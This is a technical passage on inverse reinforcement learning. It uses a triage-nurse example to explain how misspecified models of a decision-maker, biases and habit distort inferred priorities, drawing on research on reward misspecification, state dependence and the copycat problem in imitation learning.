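The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly, although someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. The fourth is only a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann note that irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a reasonable explanation would have to account for that difference. They also note that people disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their own minds. Even if the conjecture is false, the third step means that simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

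In the triage example, describing the nurse whose manager counts referrals takes three numbers (*a*, *b* and the deduction), while describing the plain softmax nurse takes two. An analyst who preferred the shorter description would report a ratio of 2 when the true one was 4.

### Whether modest assumptions are enough

Of course, nobody believes that nurses do the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and say their result is no reason for despair. They argue that the analyst needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Observation can't supply these, much as David Hume argued that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy given a reward is

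P(π|*R*) = Σ P(π|*R*, *p*)·P(*p*), with the sum running over planners,

and the analyst can't calculate it without deciding how plausible each planner was in the first place. People judge one another's preferences every day and often agree, so they presumably share such assumptions.

An analyst can rule out the absurd explanations, the reversed nurse and the nurse with fixed percentages, by making modest assumptions. It is enough to assume that the nurse wants high-risk callers seen, would rather save an appointment, and acts on both wishes to some extent. These assumptions don't rule out the explanations in the last two rows of the table, with ratios of 4 and 1.33. An auditor should worry about those two because managers do count referrals.

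To narrow the range, the analyst needs to assume a limit on the size of outside influences. Suppose he can defend the claim that they shift the log-odds of every referral by the same amount, at most 0.3 in either direction. Then *b* lies between 1.2 and 1.8, and the ratio between 1.67 and 2.5. If the limit is 0.75, the ratio lies between 1.33 and 4.

### How much harm a slightly wrong model does

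More data and a better classifier help when the analyst's program is too crude to represent the operator's policy, but not when the operator doesn't decide in the way the model assumes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* calls the second problem behavioural misspecification, and notes that the fitted reward is still well defined but need not be the operator's own.

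In the triage example, a small mistake of this kind causes a moderate error in the estimated ratio. If the manager's count lowers the log-odds of referral by 0.3, the nurse refers 76.9% of high-risk callers and 14.2% of low-risk ones. The analyst then estimates *b* as 1.8 and the ratio as 1.67 instead of 2. If the count lowers the log-odds by only 0.1, he estimates the ratio as 1.88.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether small errors in the model always do limited harm in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the actual probability that the person takes an action and the probability the model gives it. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities agree for every action.

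In the worst case, a small error in the model of the decision-maker can make the fitted weights badly wrong. This has been proved for continuous actions such as drug doses. For any log, any assumed model and any limit on how far the person's behavior diverges from that model, however small, there is a possible person who stays within the limit but whose fitted weights are badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of weights. This holds even if each recorded action was the person's most likely one.

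Suppose doctors who worry mainly about low blood pressure give about 500 ml of fluid, and those who fear giving too much give about 250 ml. One doctor in the first group has a very narrow, very tall spike in her distribution of doses at exactly 250 ml. The spike covers so few doses that it hardly changes her overall behaviour. But if the log contains only those doses, the analyst will conclude that she fears giving too much. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the spike has to coincide with the recorded actions and the log has to be unrepresentative.

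They also prove a more hopeful result:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/*c*)·E[KL],

where θ\* are the true weights and θ̃ the fitted ones. The average on the left runs over the logs the person might produce, and the one on the right over the situations she meets. The number *c* measures how sharply the logarithm of an action's probability curves downwards as the weights change. The result requires *c* to be above zero for every situation and action, a condition called strong log-concavity, and it assumes that a single set of weights fits best. Hong and colleagues give the intuition that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding.

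The bound on the squared error in the weights is proportional to the divergence, so the analyst has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the bound on the error itself. Strictly speaking, the condition also fails for the nurse. The chance that she refers a high-risk caller depends only on *a* − *b* and doesn't change when both weights rise by the same amount, so *c* is zero. The curvature is positive when averaged over both kinds of caller, which is why the errors in her ratio stayed moderate.

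A linear bound can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues bound the divergence that arises when a person has wrong beliefs about what her actions lead to. With two actions, rewards of up to 1.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, their bound is 600 times the error in her beliefs, so an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 6. A model that predicted the nurse's choices by tossing a coin would have a divergence of only 0.22.

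Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could walk past lava to a goal whose value the analyst had to infer, or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game, the analyst had to infer the landing pad's location from the flights of pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning. Hong and colleagues also trained a program to imitate ten real players, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. Small errors in the model of the decision-maker never produced large errors in the inferred reward, which became more accurate as the model approached the players' real behaviour. But the analyst had only one number to estimate in each experiment, which excludes most of the ambiguities an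 auditor faces.

### Conditions for robustness

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object to comparing weights directly, as Hong and colleagues do, because the size of a change in the weights can be misleading. Doubling every weight is a large change that leaves the person's preferences the same, while a tiny change can flip the sign of a very small weight and so reverse a preference.

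The STARC distance measures how much two rewards differ. For each reward, the analyst considers every version that differs only by shaping, or by moving reward between possible next situations without changing its expected value. He takes the smallest version and rescales it to length 1. The STARC distance is half the distance between the two results. It is 0 when both rewards rank every policy in the same order and 1 when they are exact opposites. In the triage example, where calls are separate, a ratio of 2 is 0.10 from a ratio of 1.67 and 0.27 from a ratio of 5. The reversed nurse is at a distance of 1.

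Let *f* be the planner the analyst assumes and *g* the one the person really uses. Skalse and Abate call *f* ε-robust to misspecification with *g* if four conditions hold:

- If *f*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂), the two rewards are at most ε apart. This means the fitted reward is always close to the true one.
- If *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), the two rewards are at most ε apart, so the model would not mislead the analyst even if it were right.
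- The assumed planner can produce every policy that the real one can.
- The two planners are not the same.

They prove that the softmax model meets this definition exactly when the person behaves like a softmax chooser with a slightly different reward. In symbols, *g*(*R*) = *f*(*t*(*R*)), where *t* never moves a reward by more than ε. The nurse who loses 0.3 from her log-odds acts like a softmax nurse with *b* at 1.8, so for her ε is 0.10. But the condition has to hold for every reward the analyst considers possible, and the same deduction would swamp the priorities of a nurse with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1.

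#### Errors too small to notice

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model, including the softmax rule, can guarantee a distance below 1 if the observed policy is wrong by even a tiny amount. For example, a nurse who hardly cares whom she refers, with *a* = 0.002 and *b* = 0.001, refers 50.025% of high-risk callers and 49.975% of low-risk ones. A nurse with the reverse priorities does the opposite. Their rewards differ as much as possible, but nobody could tell the nurses apart using any realistic log. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee covering every possible person, but it matters less for a nurse who refers 82% of one group and 18% of the other.

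More surprisingly, an analyst who gets the discount factor or the consequences of actions wrong by any amount can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. Suppose that, in the earlier example where referrals crowd the clinic, the nurse's discount factor is 0.9 but the analyst assumes 0.91. He can then fit the log perfectly with any crowding penalty *c*, as long as *b* = 1.5 − 0.91*c*. If *c* is 100, *b* is −89.5, which describes a nurse who strongly likes giving out appointments and strongly dislikes crowding. Under the correct discount factor, these weights make the total penalty for a referral 0.5 instead of 1.5. If *c* were 1, the total would be 1.49, so the mistake would hardly matter.

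The danger therefore comes from huge weights that almost cancel out. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting which rewards are considered might avoid it, provided the true reward isn't excluded. For the nurse, a short list of features with a plausible limit on each weight would provide such a restriction. Much of the disagreement between Skalse and Abate and Hong and colleagues is about which rewards to allow. Hong and colleagues assume a unique best fit, which excludes these cancelling weights, and Skalse and Abate reply that most real problems don't have a unique best fit.

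Misjudging how random the decision-maker's choices are only rescales the learned reward, so it does not count as an error on the STARC measure. Villin and colleagues instead measure lost performance, which they find grows with the square of the mistake.

A decision aid needs less accuracy than an audit. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes Skalse and Abate's result that an analyst who wrongly assumes softmax choice will still find the best actions if the person takes the best action more often than any other. With 0.3 deducted from her log-odds of referral, the nurse still refers most high-risk callers, so an aid built on her log would recommend referring them. If the deduction were 2, she would refer only 38% of them, and the aid would recommend self-care.

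### Building known biases into the model

Researchers have also tried to model people's departures from the softmax rule directly, as Evans and colleagues did in 2016 for false beliefs and inconsistent discounting. Their program takes many possible people, each with their own preferences, beliefs, choice noise and way of discounting the future, and calculates how probable each one is given the recorded actions.

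In one model of inconsistent discounting, a person divides the value of something *d* days away by 1 + *kd*. If *k* is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so she takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so a month ahead she plans to wait for the $110. When day 30 comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and avoids the temptation.

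In one example, a person eats out three times, twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. An analyst using a standard model would conclude that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives only a 59% probability that she prefers the café and gave in to temptation when her route took her past the doughnuts. The probability rises if the analyst initially assumes that random errors are unlikely, so the conclusion depends partly on an assumption about the planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

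False beliefs can also change which priorities explain a decision. Someone who takes a longer route may be avoiding the doughnut shop, or may want noodles and not know the noodle shop is closed.

Evans and colleagues tested whether such inferences were sensible by showing 120 people similar routes and asking them to rate several explanations. Participants gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the naive route and avoiding it for the sophisticated one. This is reasonable evidence that the model captures how people explain each other's behaviour. But the participants had already seen the person choose the café twice, and their agreement doesn't show that they were right about what she wanted.

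### When a bias reveals more than optimal behaviour

A bias can make an operator's priorities easier to learn if the analyst models it correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges between the same two cars whether she cares a lot about speed or only a little, so her driving doesn't show which. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake and leaves the road. In a simulation with four possible rewards, watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about half of the analyst's uncertainty, while watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed almost none.

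The nurse's inconsistency has the same benefit, and margin methods can't reliably find her ratio because they ignore that inconsistency. Chan and colleagues prove that, for some choices between two actions, softmax behaviour identifies the reward completely while optimal behaviour gives no information about it.

They also simulated eight kinds of bias in 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible rewards. Given enough data, every bias except one in how people perceive gains and losses revealed more about the reward, at some strength, than optimal behaviour did. The comparison used the best strength for each bias, and many other strengths made the reward harder to learn, so the result doesn't show that biases usually help.

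The benefit disappears when the model is wrong. When the analyst assumed softmax choice for people with other biases, he sometimes did worse than if he had ignored their behaviour and kept his initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she never considers a larger one further off. The analyst would conclude that the larger one can't be worth much more to her.

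An approximate model is often good enough. In many of the simulations, an analyst who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed softmax choice. The analyst did better even when mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another.

Some mistakes also matter less as the log grows. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies people who are still finding out which option is best. In one simulation with four options and 2,000 choices, the analyst misjudged how uncertain the person initially was about one option. The errors in the analyst's estimates were largest early on and generally shrank as the person gained experience. An analyst studying a newly hired nurse could reasonably give less weight to the first few months. That wouldn't correct for pressure from a manager who counts referrals, since that pressure doesn't wear off with experience.

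### Learning the biases from data

An analyst who models biases one by one must know which to include. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the whole planner from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving through small mazes. Six followed their plans exactly: one planned optimally, two discounted future rewards inconsistently, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of the first six.

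Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to produce a policy from a maze and a reward, then searched for the reward that best explained each person's behaviour. In one version, the network first trained on 7,000 examples with known rewards. In another, it was given none of the rewards but first trained to imitate an optimal planner. The table shows how much of the best possible reward someone would earn by acting optimally on the inferred reward. The last column shows the share of the optimal person's actions that each method predicted after the maze's walls moved.

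| How the method modelled the person | Reward earned, average of all 12 | Reward earned, optimal person | Actions predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained on softmax behaviour | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned from examples with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned from an optimal starting point | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
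| Learned from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner, no network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The network that learned from scratch demonstrates Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. It predicted the optimal person's actions best, even in mazes it hadn't seen, but the reward it found was almost worthless. The exact planner recovered her reward best but predicted her actions worst, partly because several actions are often equally good and it can easily pick a different one from hers. An analyst who chose the model that best predicted new decisions would have wrongly chosen the network.

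Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the biases was better than assuming the wrong ones, but that using a neural network reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it. For the optimal person, the exact planner recovered 98% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered 87% to 89%. Learning the biases also required assuming that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and either that they are close to optimal or that the analyst knows some of their rewards.

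In 2025, Schwarzer and colleagues largely overcame the loss of accuracy by training a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. The network learns from examples in which the reward is known. They argue that real people show many biases at once and that existing models capture only some of them. For instance, they class Laidlaw and Dragan's 2022 model among those that assume people are optimal apart from noise. On Shah and colleagues' mazes, their method recovered nearly all the reward for every kind of person.

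The method can learn from behaviour that doesn't attempt the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance and one trained on the true reward covered 90%, while methods that imitated the demonstrations made no progress. Schwarzer and colleagues used 1,280 training tasks, each with 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. In a related test with misleading demonstrations, cutting this to 80 tasks with 100 labels each reduced the distance covered from 78% to 2%.

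In triage, it is hard to find examples in which anyone knows the nurse's priorities. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because researchers have no direct access to a real person's reward. A service could ask its nurses to handle practice calls under a stated scoring rule, such as one missed emergency counting as much as three wasted appointments, and learn how their decisions differ from the best choices under that rule. The analyst would still have to assume that the nurses' decisions on real calls differ in the same way from what their own priorities would recommend. That is doubtful if the practice calls come at the start of a shift, with no queue and no manager counting referrals.

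## Separating habit from priorities

Habit is one of the easier distortions to model because it depends on past actions, which are already in the log. If the nurse tends to repeat herself, her last action helps to predict her next one. But it can also do so for other reasons, including her priorities.

### Reasons for repeating an action

A nurse who cares little about saving appointments may refer six callers in a row because she wants each of them seen. This preference is stable and belongs in her reward function. Expertise can look like habit because it makes decisions fast and automatic, but it responds to the case. An experienced nurse who always refers callers with a certain kind of chest pain will do so whatever she advised the previous caller. Changing course can also have real drawbacks. A doctor may keep a patient on an adequate drug because a new one would require weeks of blood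 tests, and that can be the right decision by her own standards.

These reasons often occur together. *Sources of Consumer Inertia in the Individual Health Insurance Market* identifies three reasons people stayed with the same plan on California's insurance exchange: they wanted to keep their doctors, they wanted to avoid the trouble of switching, and they weren't paying attention. Only inattention resembles habit. Keeping a doctor is a priority, and the trouble of switching is a real burden, though it would disappear if software did the paperwork.

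Psychologists test for habit by changing the value of an action's reward. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reviews experiments in which an animal learns to perform an action for food, and researchers then make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with a toxin. They let the animal act again without giving it any food. If it carries on as before, they call the action a habit, because the food's present value isn't driving it. In many studies the action didn't become habitual even after long training.

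The evidence that repetition forms habits in people is mixed. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* reports that more repetition didn't make responses more habitual, although participants said their responses felt more automatic. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, people became more likely to choose an option simply because they had chosen it often, but reward had a larger effect. Laboratory training may be too short to produce the habits of a nurse who has taken calls for ten years, but the analyst should still test for a strong habit before assuming one.

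### Whether habits store values

Researchers disagree about whether habits involve estimates of an action's value. In the value-based account, a person keeps a running estimate of how well each action has turned out and acts on it without thinking through the consequences again. Computer scientists call this model-free reinforcement learning. In the older, value-free account, a situation can trigger an action directly, without any estimate of its outcome. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, turned the older account into a computational model in which taking an action strengthens the habit, whatever the outcome.

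Suppose the nurse refers several callers with mild fevers, and the clinic reports each time that the appointment was unnecessary. Each report weakens her tendency to refer such callers on the value-based account, while each referral strengthens it on the value-free account.

The dispute matters to an analyst because a value-based habit is outdated evidence of a nurse's priorities, showing what used to work by her own standards, while a value-free habit shows only what she used to do. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues note that William James and Edward Thorndike already thought repetition could form habits regardless of reward, and *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* also argues that habits don't depend on goals. In laboratory studies, the effect of past choices supports the value-free account, but the larger effect of reward suggests that few actions are purely habitual. *Bad habits–good goals?*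 places responses on a continuum between habit and deliberate pursuit of a goal, which seems a sensible way to think about a nurse's decisions.

Value-free habit is convenient to model because its strength depends only on past actions and the situations in which they occurred. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021), in *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, calculated it with the formula

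*H*ₜ₊₁ = *H*ₜ − *d*·*H*ₜ + *g*·(1 − *H*ₜ)·(1 if the person performed the action in its usual setting, otherwise 0),

where *H* is the strength of the habit, *d* its rate of decay and *g* its rate of growth. With *g* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, three repetitions raise the strength from 0 to 0.20, 0.34 and 0.44, and further repetitions bring it to a ceiling of 0.67. They tested the formula in two studies, with 40 and 79 people who were trying to brush their teeth twice a day and had motion sensors on their toothbrushes. The calculated strength predicted brushing better than people's own ratings of their habits did. In the larger study it also beat a simple count of past behaviour.

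### What habit does to the nurse's ratio

For the triage example a simpler version is enough. Add 1 to the log-odds of whatever the nurse did on the previous call, so that her log-odds of referring are

*a*·*x* − *b* + 1 after a referral, and *a*·*x* − *b* − 1 after self-care.

Her priorities are the same as before, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1.5. Over a long run of calls she refers these shares of callers:

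| Caller | After a referral | After self-care | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 92.4% | 62.2% | 70.2% |
| Low risk | 37.8% | 7.6% | 15.6% |

Four callers in five are low risk, so her last action was usually self-care, and her habit usually pulls her towards self-care again. She refers about 265 callers in a thousand, but would refer about 310 without the habit. An analyst who leaves out the last action and fits the overall percentages will estimate *a* = 2.55 and *b* = 1.69, a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 2. Because most of her callers are low risk, this estimate understates how much she cares about high-risk callers.

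If half the calls were high risk, the same habit would leave the ratio at 2. She would refer 77.3% of high-risk callers and 22.7% of low-risk ones, so she would choose referral and self-care equally often, and the habit would favor each equally often. It would still make her choices look more erratic, lowering *a* and *b* by the same factor, to 2.45 and 1.23.

An even mix of callers doesn't always prevent this error, though. A nurse with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 would refer more than half of such callers, so her habit would make her refer even more. The analyst would estimate her ratio as 4 when it was 3. Habit exaggerates whichever action is more common, so the direction of the error depends on both the mix of cases and the nurse's priorities.

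Including the last action in the model solves the problem here, but only if the analyst includes it in the right way. Among high-risk callers, the nurse's log-odds of referral are 2.5 after a referral and 0.5 after self-care. The gap of 2 is the total strength of the habit, but the analyst can't tell from it how much of the habit pulls towards each action. If the two pulls are equal, *b* is 1.5. If only a referral makes its own repetition more likely, *b* is 2.5 and the ratio is 1.2, whereas if only self-care does, *b* is 0.5 and the ratio is 6. All three versions fit the log perfectly.

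An analyst can easily choose the wrong version by accident. Analysts usually code a yes-or-no variable as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If he codes the last action as 1 for referral and 0 for self-care, and reads *b* from the constant in the fitted formula, he will report a ratio of 1.2, which is further from the truth than the ratio he would get by ignoring habit.

The first call of each shift can help because the nurse has no recent decision to repeat. If the habit doesn't last overnight, the nurse's referral rates on those calls give the correct ratio of 2. But a year of 200 shifts has only 200 such calls, which would give a 95% range of about 1.4 to 2.6 for the ratio.

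### Why adding the previous action is not enough

The last action can also predict the next when nobody has a habit. For example, two nurses might both have *a* = 3 and no habit, but one has *b* = 0.5 and the other has *b* = 2.5. If they take equal numbers of calls and the analyst pools their logs without noting who took each call, a referral suggests that the first nurse is on duty. In the pooled log, low-risk callers are referred 29.4% of the time after a referral by the same nurse and 19.2% of the time after self-care. The estimated habit will be about 0.3 because the nurses differ.

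Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, gave economists the standard terms for this problem. State dependence means that making a choice changes the person's later choices, as habit does. Heterogeneity means that people differ in lasting ways that the data don't record, so their past choices predict their later ones without affecting them. Heckman studied work and unemployment, where the same question arises. People who were unemployed last year may struggle to find work because they were out of work, or because of whatever made them unemployed.

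Simply adding a past choice to the model doesn't separate the two. Nakamura and Nakamura (1985), who studied married women's work, quote Heckman's conclusion that such ad hoc additions give "exceedingly poor forecast equations". Economists therefore usually include both explanations. In *Identification in Some Discrete Choice Models* (2023), the value of an option to a person is

weighted features + γ·(1 if she chose this option last time, otherwise 0) + λ + a random shock,

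where γ measures state dependence and λ is that person's lasting taste for that option. With γ = 1 this gives the nurse's habit exactly. Using the same γ for every option amounts to assuming that the habit pulls equally in both directions.

With long logs, the analyst can estimate a separate λ for each nurse. With short ones, errors in those estimates can distort γ, but he can sometimes cancel λ out. Consider four low-risk calls in a row that begin with a referral and end with self-care, with one more referral in between. The order can be

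- refer, refer, self-care, self-care; or
- refer, self-care, refer, self-care.

A nurse without a habit produces both orders equally often, regardless of how often she refers callers. The nurse with the habit produces the first order about 7.4 times as often as the second, because she is more likely to repeat her previous choice. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) uses related methods for cases where a person's earlier choices can also affect later situations, as when a referral crowds the clinic.

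*Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) applies the distinction to shoppers who keep buying the same brand, either because they have a lasting taste for it or because buying it once makes them more likely to buy it again. Earlier studies assumed a particular distribution of tastes across shoppers. The paper avoids that assumption by allowing each shopper her own lasting tastes. But even if it finds the second effect, called state dependence, the cause could be habit or the cost of switching.

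Separate tastes account only for lasting differences. During a flu outbreak, callers may for several days be sicker than their risk flags suggest, and the nurse's referrals will come in runs that look like habit. Assumptions about such temporary influences can change the conclusion. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* reports that economists had agreed that lasting differences were very important in explaining why women stayed in or out of work. In 1999 Hyslop allowed unrecorded influences to persist from one year to the next, and the lasting differences became much less important.

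### Cases in random order

The most convincing studies rely on how the cases arise, because better formulas can't settle these disputes. If callers reach a nurse in random order, the unrecorded facts about one caller are unrelated to her advice to the previous caller. Once the analyst accounts for lasting differences between nurses, any remaining link between successive decisions must come from the nurse.

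*Path Dependency in Physician Decisions* (Jin, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that emergency doctors' treatment decisions for one patient were positively correlated with their decisions for the previous patient. The correlation was stronger when the right decision was uncertain, when the two patients were similar, and when the doctor was inexperienced or tired.

*Autocorrelation in Sequential Medical Decisions*, an earlier presentation of the research, describes the design. Patients arrive unexpectedly and hospitals fix doctors' shifts in advance, so the order in which a doctor sees patients is close to random once the analysis accounts for the time and the patients' characteristics. Jin and colleagues tested whether admitting one patient predicted admitting the next, with a separate constant for each doctor and controls for age, sex, race, severity and diagnosis. Because a major accident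 can bring in several similar patients at once, they also checked the result without patients who shared a diagnosis with the previous one. They ran further checks for crowding and bed supply. The link between decisions appeared only within a shift, which supports using the first decision of a shift as a comparison.

The severity of the previous patient's condition didn't predict whether the doctor admitted the next patient, which fits less well with a simple habit. Doctors admit more of the severely ill, so a doctor who merely repeated her last action should also admit more of the patients who come after them. In the triage example, the nurse with the habit refers 39.7% of callers who follow a high-risk caller and 23.2% of those who follow a low-risk one. Perhaps a very sick patient makes the next one look healthier by comparison, and this offsets the habit. An analyst with a triage log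 should test whether the previous caller's risk predicts whether the next caller is referred. If callers arrive in random order, differences in the nurses' priorities alone would not produce such a pattern.

Jin and colleagues also changed their explanation for the link. In the presentation, they proposed that doctors keep using the same decision rule to avoid thinking. In the published article, they argue that the previous patient comes to mind and anchors the next decision. Either would be a confounder in an audit, since neither concerns what the doctor wants for her patients.

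Recent cases can also affect decisions in ways that differ from habit, and the model needs separate terms for these effects. According to HealthDay (2021), the researcher Ly found that doctors tested an average of 9% of patients for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In the ten days after one of their patients received that diagnosis, the rate rose by 1.4 percentage points. The recent case prompted the extra testing, perhaps by making the condition easier to bring to mind. Quartz's *Previous deliveries influence a doctor's choice of a C-section* describes a study of 86,000 health records by the economist Manasvini Singh. After complications in one delivery, doctors were more likely to switch between vaginal delivery and caesarean section for the next patient. A model that only allowed for repetition would leave out these effects or misclassify them as a change in priorities.

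### Newcomers, fresh choices and changed options

Another approach is to compare people who can repeat an earlier choice with people who have no earlier choice to repeat. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large firm that changed its health plans and required employees to choose again, which gave him a record of choices made without a default. In later years, employees who did nothing kept the plan they had, even though its price had changed.

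New employees still had to make a fresh choice. When the premium for comprehensive cover rose, that year's newcomers were much less likely to choose it than employees who had joined a year earlier, many of whom already had it as their default. The two groups, each of about 1,500 people, were almost identical demographically (Handel, *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets*, LSE, 2014). Joining a year apart is unlikely to have given them very different priorities.

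Handel estimated the size of the inertia with a choice model that also included employees' health risks and attitudes to risk. He estimated that employees gave up an average of $2,032 a year by not moving to the best plan for them. The comparison between the two groups is strong evidence that inertia was substantial, but the exact figure depends more heavily on the model. The figure also covers every reason for staying put, including the effort of reading about other plans. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* estimates inertia costs on California's exchange at 44% of the average premium, so the effect Handel found doesn't seem to be peculiar to one employer.

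Newly hired nurses are a weaker comparison group than newly insured employees because they also have less experience. Experienced nurses who change employers avoid this problem, but they get new managers. A service could instead create fresh choices by giving the same nurses recorded calls in random order, with long gaps between calls.

A change in the options can also reveal habit, much as devaluing food does in an experiment. If evening clinics halve the cost of an appointment, a nurse without a habit should refer more callers as soon as she knows about them. A habit that depends only on the last call would delay the increase by a few calls, while one built up over months could delay it for weeks. A nurse who learned about the clinics late would show a similar delay, so the analyst needs to know when she found out.

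### Copies that repeat the last action

Imitation learning can produce something that looks like habit even when the expert has none. A driver who is braking now was probably braking a moment ago, so a program that copies her can predict most of her actions by repeating the previous one. In 2019 de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this kind of mistake causal confusion. Their example was a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A program trained with the light in view can learn to brake in response to the light instead of the road ahead.

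Wen and colleagues named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian stepping into the road. The expert brakes at once, while the copy brakes late or not at all. The usual test on held-out data misses this fault because the copy predicts the expert's recorded actions very well. The copy fails when it drives, because it then repeats its own previous action rather than the expert's.

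An hourly hospital log could easily cause the same problem. If doctors review treatment only every four hours, a program that always repeats the last treatment will be right at least three times out of four without using any patient data. Adding the last action to an IRL model has a similar risk. A patient's condition changes slowly, so the last treatment partly indicates how ill she is, and the model may attribute a decision to that treatment when the doctor based it on her blood pressure. Unrelated decisions made in random order largely avoid this problem.

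Deleting the previous action from the data may not help, because programs often learn to recover it from a series of observations, as *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes. For instance, a program that sees two successive photographs of the road can work out whether the car was slowing down. The paper proposes giving more weight in training to moments when the expert's action changes. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second program to recover the previous action from the imitating program's internal representation, and trained the imitating program to make this difficult. That helped considerably in six simulated control tasks, but not much when the imitating program had to learn from images.

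*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes two further remedies. One hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples, and the other penalises a copy for relying on information leaked from past actions. The paper also introduces a simulator and benchmark for the problem in driving, which suggests that nobody had fully solved it by then.

### Two systems in one person

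Some repeated choices reflect a conflict within the person, such as between a wish to lose weight and the appeal of a doughnut. Alexander Peysakhovich adapted IRL to such conflicts in *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2*. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slower and more deliberate. System 2 makes the final choice but pays a cost for overruling system 1. The value of an action is

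*V*(*a*) = *r*₂(*a*) − ψ·(*r*₁(*a*\*) − *r*₁(*a*)),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two systems' rewards, *a*\* is the action system 1 likes best, and ψ measures how hard self-control is.

Suppose system 1 assigns a value of 1 to a doughnut and 0 to a kale smoothie, while system 2 assigns −1 and 1. The doughnut is worth −1 overall and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the person chooses the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2. If she is choosing today for tomorrow, system 1 has less influence because it discounts the future more heavily. With the paper's discount factors, 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, she would choose tomorrow's smoothie if ψ is at most 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 would therefore eat a doughnut today and order a smoothie for tomorrow.

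Peysakhovich simulated people walking through a grid that contained a doughnut and a smoothie. Those who started far from the doughnut detoured around it to reach the smoothie, but those who started close to it ate it. Ordinary IRL inferred that they liked doughnuts, so an assistant relying on it would offer them a doughnut rather than nothing, against system 2's wishes. The two-system version correctly inferred that only system 1 liked doughnuts.

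However, the analyst had a lot of help, including the true discount factors and 50 simulated walks from every starting square. He also needed to know whether system 1 expects to get its way later or anticipates system 2's interference. When he wrongly assumed that it expects to get its way, he got the wrong answer, although the reverse mistake still gave the right order of preferences. Finding the best fit was also slow. Above all, the method assumes that system 2's reward is what the person really wants, which no log can establish.

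The nurse's habit fits this framework if system 1 gives a reward of 1 for repeating the last action and ψ is 1. But a real drawback to switching would produce exactly the same log, so the analyst would have to decide that repetition belongs to system 1. When choices take effect immediately, the two rewards add together, and the analyst can't separate them, however many calls are recorded. Peysakhovich's method can separate them because the two systems give future rewards different weights.

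An analyst could use the same idea by describing a set of callers to a nurse and asking her to decide how she would handle them the following week. She wouldn't be making these decisions right after another call, so a large difference from her decisions on similar real calls could be a sign of habit. It could also mean that she told the analyst what she thought her manager wanted to hear.

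## Separating fatigue from priorities

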